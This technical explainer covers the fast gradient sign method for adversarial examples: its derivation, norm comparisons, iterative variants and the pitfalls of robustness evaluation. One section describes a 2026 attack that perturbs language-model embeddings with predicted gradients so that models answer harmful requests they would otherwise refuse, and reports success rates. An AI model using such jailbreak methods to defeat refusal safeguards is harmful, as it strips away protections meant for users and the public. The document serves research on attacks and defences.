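# The Fast Gradient Sign Method: Perturbation Norms, the Linear Explanation, and Trainability Against Robustness

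## Classifiers, input gradients and small worst-case changes

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the input to a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. It changes every input value, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, by the same small amount, up or down depending on which direction increases the classifier's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and argued that it works because neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. When an input has many dimensions, a linear response lets many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Engineers build networks that way because near-linear networks are easy to train. If the argument is right, there is a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, at least until someone finds optimisation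 methods that can train more nonlinear models.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, though a person would still label them correctly. They remain a security problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes defence against them as a well-known challenge that needs more research.

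### Scores, confidence and loss

A classifier takes a list of n numbers and returns a label. The input dimension n is 784 for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, and 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel. From these numbers the network computes one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score zᵢ and dividing by the total:

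pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This is why the course notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) treat the scores as unnormalised log probabilities. The largest of the pᵢ is the classifier's confidence. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between scores. That dependence is exponential, so raising the second score from 1 to 6 makes the classifier pick the second class with 98% confidence.

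High confidence therefore means only that there is a wide gap between scores, not that the input resembles the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits. For 98.35% of the images, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%.

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is. The loss approaches zero as p approaches one and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

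### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss depends on the network's weights, θ, and the input, x. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack as the same kind of optimisation, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a change δ to the input that increases the loss.

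Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ

Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over small δ

Here y is the correct label. Training and attacks use different gradients, where a gradient is the list of derivatives that gives the slope of the loss in every direction. The training gradient has one entry for each weight, and the input gradient, used in attacks, has one for each input value. For example, the derivative of a single linear score, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with respect to the weight wᵢ is xᵢ, so a training step moves the weights along the input vector. Its derivative with respect to the input xᵢ is wᵢ, so an attack moves the input along the weight vector.

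For a network with several layers, the chain rule carries the derivative back through each layer in turn. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they posted online four years later, wrote this out for a network with one hidden layer. Let vₖᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit k, δₖ the output of that unit after a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), wₖ the weight from the unit to the output, and g the output itself, which passes through another sigmoid. Then

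∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

The corresponding derivative for the weight vₖᵢ is g(1 − g) wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) xᵢ. Both derivatives contain the factor δₖ(1 − δₖ), which is at most a quarter and falls almost to zero when the unit saturates, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1. A saturated unit is therefore hard to train, because hardly any gradient reaches its weights, and hard to disturb, because small changes in the input hardly change its output. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the same connection between trainability and fragility for networks in general.

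Modern networks mostly avoid units that saturate at both ends. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. A ReLU is a maxout unit with two sums, one of them fixed at zero (*Training deep neural networks with low precision multiplications*, 2014). In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) designed the maxout unit to be easy to train with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of units at each training step. They tested it on two image collections often used in research on adversarial examples: MNIST, with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 colour training images at 32 by 32 pixels. Their best maxout networks trained without added or transformed images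 misclassified 0.45% of the MNIST test images and 11.68% of the CIFAR-10 ones. These were record results at the time, so the fragility of maxout networks is not due to poor models.

Networks of ReLU or maxout units are piecewise linear. They divide the input space into regions, and within each one every logit is an exactly linear function of the input, with a constant gradient. The gradient jumps at the border between two regions. The loss curves even inside a region because of the softmax. Piecewise linearity alone is not enough to predict how a network responds to attacks, since a function made of enough small linear pieces can bend as sharply as any other. The response depends on how much the gradient changes within the distance an attacker may move the input.

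### How small is small

We need a way to measure that distance. Suppose an attacker changes three input values by δ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.02), on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

- The max norm is the largest absolute entry, here 0.02.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 0.05.

If the attacker also changes the middle value by 0.02, the max norm stays the same, while the L2 norm rises to about 0.035 and the L1 norm to 0.06. Under a max-norm limit, no input value may change by more than the budget, ε. An attacker can therefore change every input value by the full ε at once, as FGSM does.

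Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of digital images. A camera that stores 8 bits per pixel discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, and a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of differences smaller than that. This argument is persuasive for a very small ε, but it does not cover the ε of 0.25 that they used on MNIST, which is about 64 times coarser than 8-bit precision. They justified that value on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A "small" change can therefore be invisible in one experiment and visible but harmless to a human reader in another, so a robustness figure means little without its ε and pixel scale.

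The choice of norm is also open to dispute. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the max norm reasonable but arbitrary. Under the max norm, changing one corner pixel by ε is the same size as changing every pixel by ε, although the two changes do not look equally large to a person. They prefer the L2 norm.

### What the attacker knows

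An attacker needs the network's architecture and weights to compute an input gradient. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with this access white-box. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, and gray-box attacks lie between the two. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may also fail once the weights leak.

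Biggio and colleagues had made much the same distinction in 2013. Their attacker with "perfect knowledge" knew the trained model and could move an input up to a maximum distance from its starting point. Their attacker with limited knowledge had to collect similar data, train a substitute model and attack that instead. They mainly applied this to detecting malicious PDF files, where an attacker cannot freely remove content without breaking the file. Images have no such restriction, since an attacker can raise or lower each pixel independently. This makes images convenient for theory, but it also favors the attacker.

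An attacker can look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, or set a fixed limit on the size of the change and do as much damage as possible within it. The work that gave adversarial examples their name took the first approach. Biggio and colleagues took the second, arguing that an input which only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by shifting the threshold a little. FGSM also works within a fixed limit.

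### The 2013 discovery

Attacks on classifiers were not new by then. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could evade linear spam filters. Deep networks were another matter, since they had just begun to outperform everything else at recognising images, and many people hoped that their nonlinearity would protect them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

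minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying in its valid range

Here f(x) is the label that the network assigns to x. No formula solves this problem for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the answer with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that takes repeated steps and uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. The constraint on pixel values makes the problem "box-constrained". The method was reliable but slow, because each image required its own optimisation with many gradient computations. They also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, which helped the network somewhat, but L-BFGS was too slow to make this practical at scale.

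On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the altered pictures looked identical to the originals. Reading-group slides from Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), reproduce some of the results, including a figure in which the network labels every altered photograph an ostrich. On digits, a root-mean-square change of 0.063 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. With n = 784 pixels, that is an L2 norm of about 1.8. Larger random noise still left the network right about half the time, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

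Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, and so almost never appear in a test set. Yet they are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so one lies close to nearly every test image. Tanay and Griffin illustrate the idea with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative, and is right for every irrational number but wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test. But every interval contains rational numbers, so there are errors arbitrarily close to every test case. On this account, the space of images is full of tiny pockets where the network is wrong, and extreme nonlinearity makes these pockets possible.

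The pockets hypothesis explains how a classifier can have high test accuracy and still be fragile at every input. Training minimises the average loss over the data, and points that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to that average. But the hypothesis lacks a mechanism. Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce a decision rule as strange as the one that separates rationals from irrationals.

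The Carnegie Mellon notes show that the matter was still unsettled in November 2014. They report no overfitting in any obvious sense, since the networks did well on new images from the same source. Szegedy and colleagues had also pointed to the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The notes question this explanation because the paper could give only an upper bound on the constant, and a global bound does not show that the trouble occurs near real images. One member of the group wondered whether the cause was simply high dimension, because most of a region's volume in a high-dimensional space lies close to its surface, so most points might be near some decision boundary. The notes also call for someone to try the experiment on a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier, which Biggio and colleagues had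 already done.

Two of the 2013 findings fit the pockets hypothesis badly. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for softmax regression, which computes its scores as weighted sums of the inputs. The boundary between any two of its classes is flat and has no pockets, so adversarial examples don't require extreme nonlinearity. Pockets are an even worse explanation for the second finding, that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled others, including networks with different architectures and networks trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that separately trained models also often agreed on the same wrong class. If pockets were accidents of a particular training run, a second network should have them in different places.

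## How the fast gradient sign method builds a perturbation

If small linear effects add up across thousands of input values, an attacker should be able to work out from one gradient which way to change every pixel, without the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues ran in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that takes a few lines to derive.

### The best step for a linear loss

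Let g be the input gradient at x, and let η be the change that the attacker adds. When η is small, the loss is close to its first-order approximation:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g·η

Here g·η stands for g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ. The attacker cannot change the first term, so they try to make g·η as large as possible while keeping every entry of η between −ε and ε.

The max norm limits each entry separately, so the attacker can solve for one pixel at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice for ηᵢ is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference to first order, and the sign function returns zero, which leaves the pixel alone. Putting the entries back together gives

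η = ε sign(g), with a predicted rise of g·η = ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The first-order damage is therefore the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient.

Unlike a max-norm budget, an L2 budget is shared among the pixels. Each pixel's change uses up budget in proportion to its square, so the attacker does best with large changes where the loss is steep and small ones where it is nearly flat. The best changes are proportional to the gradient, so the attacker steps along g itself. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that the first-order rise in the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For a budget in the p-norm, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the dual of the max norm, the limit of very large p, is the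 L1 norm.

| Limit on the change | Best first-order step | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most ε | ε sign(g) | ε times the L1 norm of g |
| L2 norm at most ε | ε g / ‖g‖₂ | ε times the L2 norm of g |
| L1 norm at most ε | All of ε on the steepest pixel | ε times the max norm of g |

For an input with four values, a gradient g = (0.5, −2, 0.1, 0) and a budget ε = 0.1, the sign step is η = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0). It raises the loss by 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.26, which equals ε times the L1 norm of g, 2.6. The L2 length of this step is √0.03, or about 0.173. A step of the same length along the gradient is (0.042, −0.168, 0.008, 0), and it raises the loss by 0.36. This is a larger increase, but the step changes the second value by 0.168, which exceeds the limit of 0.1.

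Scaling the gradient down to fit the limit raises the loss less than taking its sign. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes two relatives of FGSM that keep the gradient's proportions. One divides the gradient by its L2 norm and the other by its largest absolute entry. In the example, the second gives (0.025, −0.1, 0.005, 0), which stays within the limit but raises the loss by only 0.21. The sign step raises it more because it changes every pixel with a nonzero slope by the full allowance, even the third, where the slope is a twentieth as steep as at the second.

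This works only if the signs are right. Of the eight ways to choose plus or minus for the first three values, four lower the loss and only one reaches 0.26. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same point about images, where the contributions of the pixels add up under an attack but mostly cancel under random noise.

### Where the step is exact

For one kind of classifier the sign step is the worst possible change within the budget, with no approximation involved. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with a single linear score. Define the margin as m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its input gradient is

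g = −y σ(−m) w

where σ is the sigmoid function. Since σ(−m) is always positive, the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w) wherever x happens to be. The step η = −εy sign(w) reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁. No other change within the budget can reduce it further, and a smaller margin always means a larger loss. Every image of the same class gets the same perturbation, and images of the other class get its negative.

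The choice of η is exact here, but the predicted rise in loss can be far off, because the loss curves even when the score is linear. For example, if an image has a margin of 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 4, the attack moves the margin to −2, and the classifier's probability for the correct class falls from 88% to 12%. The loss rises by 2, from 0.13 to 2.13, while the first-order formula predicts a rise of only 4 × σ(−2), or about 0.48.

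With three or more classes, the guarantee no longer holds, even for a linear classifier. The gradient of the softmax loss is a sum over the wrong classes of the difference between each class's weights and those of the correct class, multiplied by that wrong class's current probability. As the input moves, these probabilities change, and some entries of the gradient can change sign. In a deep network, the slopes of the scores also change whenever the input crosses from one linear region into another. FGSM computes the gradient only at the starting point, so it doesn't account for these changes.

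*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports tests of FGSM on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, using all 50,000 validation images. With ε given on a scale from 0 to 255, FGSM halved accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. This plateau means that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the network's scores once each pixel has changed by 10 or 20 levels. If the scores changed linearly with ε, an image that had crossed into a wrong class would stay wrong, and a larger ε would push more images across.

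### The algorithm and its first results

In code, the attack needs a trained network, an image x with its label y, and a budget ε on the same scale as the pixels.

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss for the label y.
2. Run backpropagation to get the input gradient g.
3. Compute x + ε sign(g).
4. Clip every pixel to the valid range, such as 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula includes only the first three steps. The CleverHans library of standard attacks offers the fourth, clipping, as an option (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). Clipping matters most for images with many pure black or white pixels. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly 0, so clipping cancels every change that would push a background pixel lower. Clipping makes the attack weaker in theory, but it produces an image that a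 file can store. The attack is still exact for logistic regression after clipping, because each pixel moves as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss.

The first results, from 2014, were on networks that nobody had trained to resist attack.

| Classifier | Images | ε and pixel scale | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25, pixels from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
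| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25, pixels from 0 to 1 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, only 3s and 7s | 0.25, pixels from 0 to 1 | 99% | not reported |

The logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits. Its perturbation is just the sign pattern of its weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person looking at this pattern would not connect it to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

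The CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with the MNIST one. It is a fifth of a standard deviation after preprocessing, and nobody can convert it into ordinary pixel steps without the preprocessing code. The same caution applies to the best-known example in the field. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classifies an image as a panda and then, after an invisible change, as a gibbon. The ε there is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that step would be 0.0039, so GoogLeNet's scale must be nearly twice as wide. The example is also a single image, so it gives no error rate.

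Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that deep networks are close to linear. It does show that one gradient contains enough information to fool an ordinary network most of the time. But a perturbation limit of 0.25 is large, and the deep network was slightly more robust than the linear one, for which the step is closer to optimal.

### Aiming at a class, starting at random, taking many steps

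FGSM moves an image away from its correct label without choosing where it ends up. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet this often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. To aim at a chosen class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and steps downhill instead of uphill:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, t))

Lowering this loss raises the probability of t. With only two classes, this is the same step as before, since making one class more likely makes the other less likely. With more classes the two steps differ, and the usual target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image. If the attack works, the network might classify a dog as an airplane. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a similar method in 2014, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. On CIFAR-10, a single step towards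 a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

Another variant takes a random step before it looks at the gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, introduced it to get away from the immediate surroundings of the image, where some networks have a sharply curved loss and a misleading gradient. The software library *Torchattacks* (2020) gives the formula:

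x₀ = x + α sign(r), where r is random Gaussian noise

x′ = x₀ + (ε − α) sign(∇ loss at x₀)

The two steps together never exceed ε. If the loss were linear, the random step would only weaken the attack. With α = ε/2, it would move about half the pixels in the wrong direction, and the gradient step would just return them to their original values, so the expected rise in loss would be half that of plain FGSM. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the random version did clearly more damage at the same ε, including to networks with ordinary training. This is hard to explain unless the gradient at the image itself is often a poor guide to which direction raises the loss.

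Wong, Rice and Kolter use a different random start in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They draw the starting point uniformly from the whole allowed region, take one sign step and clip the result back into the region, so some pixels change by less than the limit. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the expected L2 length of such a perturbation is at most ε√n, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation. They argue that the random start helps mainly because the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations.

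The most important change is to repeat the step. Kurakin and colleagues called their version the basic iterative method:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α sign(∇ loss at xₖ)), starting from x₀ = x

The iterative attack clips each pixel after every step to keep it within the valid range and within ε of its original value. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" uses a step of α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and runs the attack for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 8 that means ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach its limit. Because the attack computes a new gradient at each step, a pixel that started in the wrong direction can reverse. If the gradient never changed sign, all ten steps would move each pixel in the same direction and the attack would produce the same result as FGSM. The difference between the one-step and many-step results is therefore a rough measure of how nonlinear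 the network is within ε of the original image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure described as a standard method of constrained optimisation, with the clipping as a projection onto the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the usual test of robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They start it from a random point in the region and can restart it many times. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 up to 20 steps of 2 within a budget of 8 out of 255. When they ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images, the runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack based on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss. The conjecture concerns the networks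 they tried, and they acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

### The cost of a gradient

Backpropagation computes all n derivatives in one backward pass. Nudging one pixel value at a time and rerunning the network would take 3,072 extra runs for a CIFAR-10 image. FGSM therefore needs one forward and one backward pass, while an attack with k steps needs k of each. The difference matters when a developer wants a new perturbation for every image at every step of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter count an epoch (one pass through the data) of training on FGSM examples as equal in computation to two ordinary epochs. By the same count, an epoch with seven-step PGD is equal to about eight.

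In May 2026 a group at Spotify found a way to drop the backward pass as well. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, attack language models. These first turn each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack perturbs those numbers so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. As the input passes through the network, each layer produces a list of intermediate values, its hidden state h. Ciosek and colleagues predict the gradient from h with a linear formula:

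g ≈ A h + b

They fit A and b beforehand by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, on examples whose true gradients they compute. At attack time, the network runs only as far as the chosen middle layer, the formula predicts the gradient, and the attack takes a sign step as usual. The theoretical argument for a linear formula applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, in which the hidden state and the gradient follow a joint Gaussian distribution and the best prediction of one from the other is linear. For real networks, the evidence for a linear formula is experimental.

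On prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the predicted-gradient version of FGSM increased the number of successful attacks per second on Qwen3-4B from 0.65 to 4.11 by making many more attempts. However, the share of prompts on which the attack worked fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. On Llama-2-7B, that share fell from 18.6% to 15.4%. On a second collection, JailbreakBench, the predicted-gradient version had no successes on either model, while the exact gradient worked on 6% of prompts for each.

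In a related test on a third model, Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the right sign for 61% of entries on HarmBench, where guessing would get 50%. If all the entries were equally large, a sign step with 61% agreement would keep 22% of the first-order rise in loss. A one-step attack needs little precision, since a gradient this inaccurate still works against a model some of the time. Attacks with repeated steps need more. On Qwen3-4B, ten steps with exact gradients raised the success rate to 35.6%, while ten steps with predicted ones lowered it to 3.9%, probably because the errors compound.

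The attack also saves time overall only after it has been run on enough examples to make up for the time spent on fitting. In the case that Ciosek and colleagues measured, this took between 1,280 and 2,113 examples, and a new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new fit. An ordinary chatbot user can't carry out the attack, because users type text and have no access to the embeddings.

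### Current uses, and what surviving the attack proves

FGSM now serves mostly as a component or a quick check. It is the basic step inside PGD, it generates training examples with little computation, and software libraries include it as standard. Researchers also still use it as a baseline for new attacks. In *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*, Goyal and Chaudhari (2026) report that FGSM reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images from 95.8% to 35.6%, while the basic iterative method reduced it to 2.5%. FGSM's crudeness can also be useful. When Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, those made with FGSM best kept their adversarial effect, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

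An FGSM attack that fools a network shows that the network is fragile, but a failed attack shows only that one point in the allowed region is harmless. For a CIFAR-10 image, that region has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and FGSM tests only one of them, selected using a gradient that may point the wrong way.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed that passing a robustness test can be misleading. They trained one copy of Inception v3 normally and another on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, then attacked both at ε = 8 out of 255. The table gives each model's accuracy.

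| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The second network is almost immune to the single-step attack, but it is about as fragile as the first when the attack takes repeated steps of the same total size. Tramèr and colleagues traced the misleading single-step result to gradient masking, meaning that training had made the network's gradient uninformative.

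FGSM has another defect when the network has been trained on FGSM images. The attack uses the correct label to build the perturbation, and the network can learn to infer the label from that perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones, and they advised against using FGSM to evaluate robustness.

FGSM can overstate a network's robustness even when the defence is genuine. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD, and it kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, both with a budget of 8 out of 255. They call evaluations that rely on FGSM alone "not fully reliable", and give as an example a 2015 report by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that a network kept 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network could not keep that accuracy against every attack of this size, because an attacker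 who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

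## How large the perturbation is in different norms

A perturbation can be tiny at every pixel and still have a large L2 norm. If no gradient entry is zero, the sign step changes each of the n input values by ε. Its max norm is therefore ε, its L2 norm is √(nε²) = ε√n, and its L1 norm is εn. The table gives these norms for three common settings, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | n | ε | L2 norm | L1 norm |
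|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 196 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 | 96 |
| Colour photographs, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 8/255 (0.031) | 12.2 | 4,722 |

Zero gradients and clipping often reduce the L1 and L2 norms of real perturbations. If k pixels don't change and the rest change by ε, the L2 norm is ε√(n − k). On an MNIST digit, clipping might keep 300 background pixels at zero, which would cut the L2 norm from 7.0 to 5.5 and the L1 norm from 196 to 121.

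Even 5.5 is about three times the 1.8 that Szegedy and colleagues needed on digits in 2013, when they searched for the smallest change that would fool the network.

### Converting between norms and image sizes

Whether an L2 norm of 12.2 is large depends on the image's own L2 norm. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the image's norm is 0.5√n, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for the photograph. In both cases, the L2 norm of a sign step with ε = 8/255 is 6.3% of the image's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the statistics of natural images hardly change with resolution or cropping, so the average squared pixel value stays the same and the image's L2 norm grows like √n. The perturbation's norm also grows like √n, so the ratio stays constant.

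The mean squared error per pixel, which is the squared L2 norm divided by n, does not depend on image size either. For a full sign step it is ε², or about 0.001 when ε = 8/255. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, used this measure to compare images from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool each network, and typical errors were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or root-mean-square changes of 0.001 to 0.01 per value. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit step, so saving such an image as an 8-bit file would probably round most of the changes away.

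To compare budgets across norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the conversion

ε_p = ε n^(1/p)

where ε is the max-norm budget and ε_p the matching budget in the p-norm. It gives ε√n for the L2 norm and εn for the L1 norm. They tested the L2 case on CIFAR-10 by training some networks against L2 perturbations and others against max-norm ones, at many budgets. When they plotted accuracy and vulnerability against the converted budget, the two sets of curves almost coincided.

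The conversion is less convincing for the L1 norm because it fits perturbations that spread evenly over the pixels, while the worst-case L1 step puts the whole budget on one pixel value. The L2 norm of that step equals its L1 norm, which would be 96 for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, although no pixel value can change by more than 1. An attacker who respects the valid range would have to change about a hundred values as much as possible, which gives an L2 norm of up to 9.8, compared with 1.74 for the sign step. The worst-case steps have the same L2 length only for the max norm and the L2 norm, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state in an appendix that this holds for all three norms.

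Comparing budgets in different norms without converting them easily leads to mistakes. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only 0.009, or 2.3 levels out of 255. That is less than a third of the change allowed by a max-norm budget of 0.031, even though 0.5 is about sixteen times 0.031. A fixed L2 budget also allows a smaller change per value as images grow. Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 1.74 changes each value by 16 levels on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

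An experiment by Tanay and Griffin shows the same effect. They attacked linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s, using the original 28 by 28 images and versions enlarged to 200 by 200. To make the classifier wrong on 99% of the test digits, they needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The second norm is nearly seven times the first, but the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.16 in both cases.

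Which attack is stronger depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran several attacks on the same ten networks. When they limited the max norm, the attacks designed for that norm did the most damage. When they limited the L2 norm to ε√n, the L2 attacks did the most.

### Gradient, sign and random directions

The reversal follows from the first-order effect of each step. Three perturbations can have the same L2 norm, ε√n: one that points along the gradient g, the sign step, and one that changes every value by ε with a sign chosen by coin flip.

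To first order, the gradient step raises the loss by ε√n‖g‖₂ and the sign step by ε‖g‖₁. The ratio of the second to the first is

‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂)

This ratio equals 1 if all the entries of g have the same size, and falls towards 1/√n if one entry is much larger than the rest. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation, so the sign step keeps about 80% of the gradient step's effect. The figure is lower for distributions with more extreme values, such as 71% for a Laplace distribution. An attacker under a max-norm limit therefore loses little by discarding the sizes of the entries, though an attacker under an L2 limit would do better to keep them.

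Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that in trained CIFAR-10 networks, the average L1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to its average L2 norm, whatever the training method. The ratio must therefore have been about the same for all of these networks, but this does not show that it was 80%.

With random signs sᵢ, the change in the loss is ε(s₁g₁ + … + sₙgₙ). Each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average change is zero. The average of the squared change is ε²(g₁² + … + gₙ²), because the products of different terms average to zero. The typical size of the change is the square root of this, ε‖g‖₂, which is smaller than the effect of the gradient step by a factor of exactly √n for any gradient.

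| Direction, all with L2 norm ε√n | First-order change in loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 224 by 224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | ε√n‖g‖₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of the gradient, Gaussian entries | ε‖g‖₁ | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Random signs, typical size | ±ε‖g‖₂ | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.26% |

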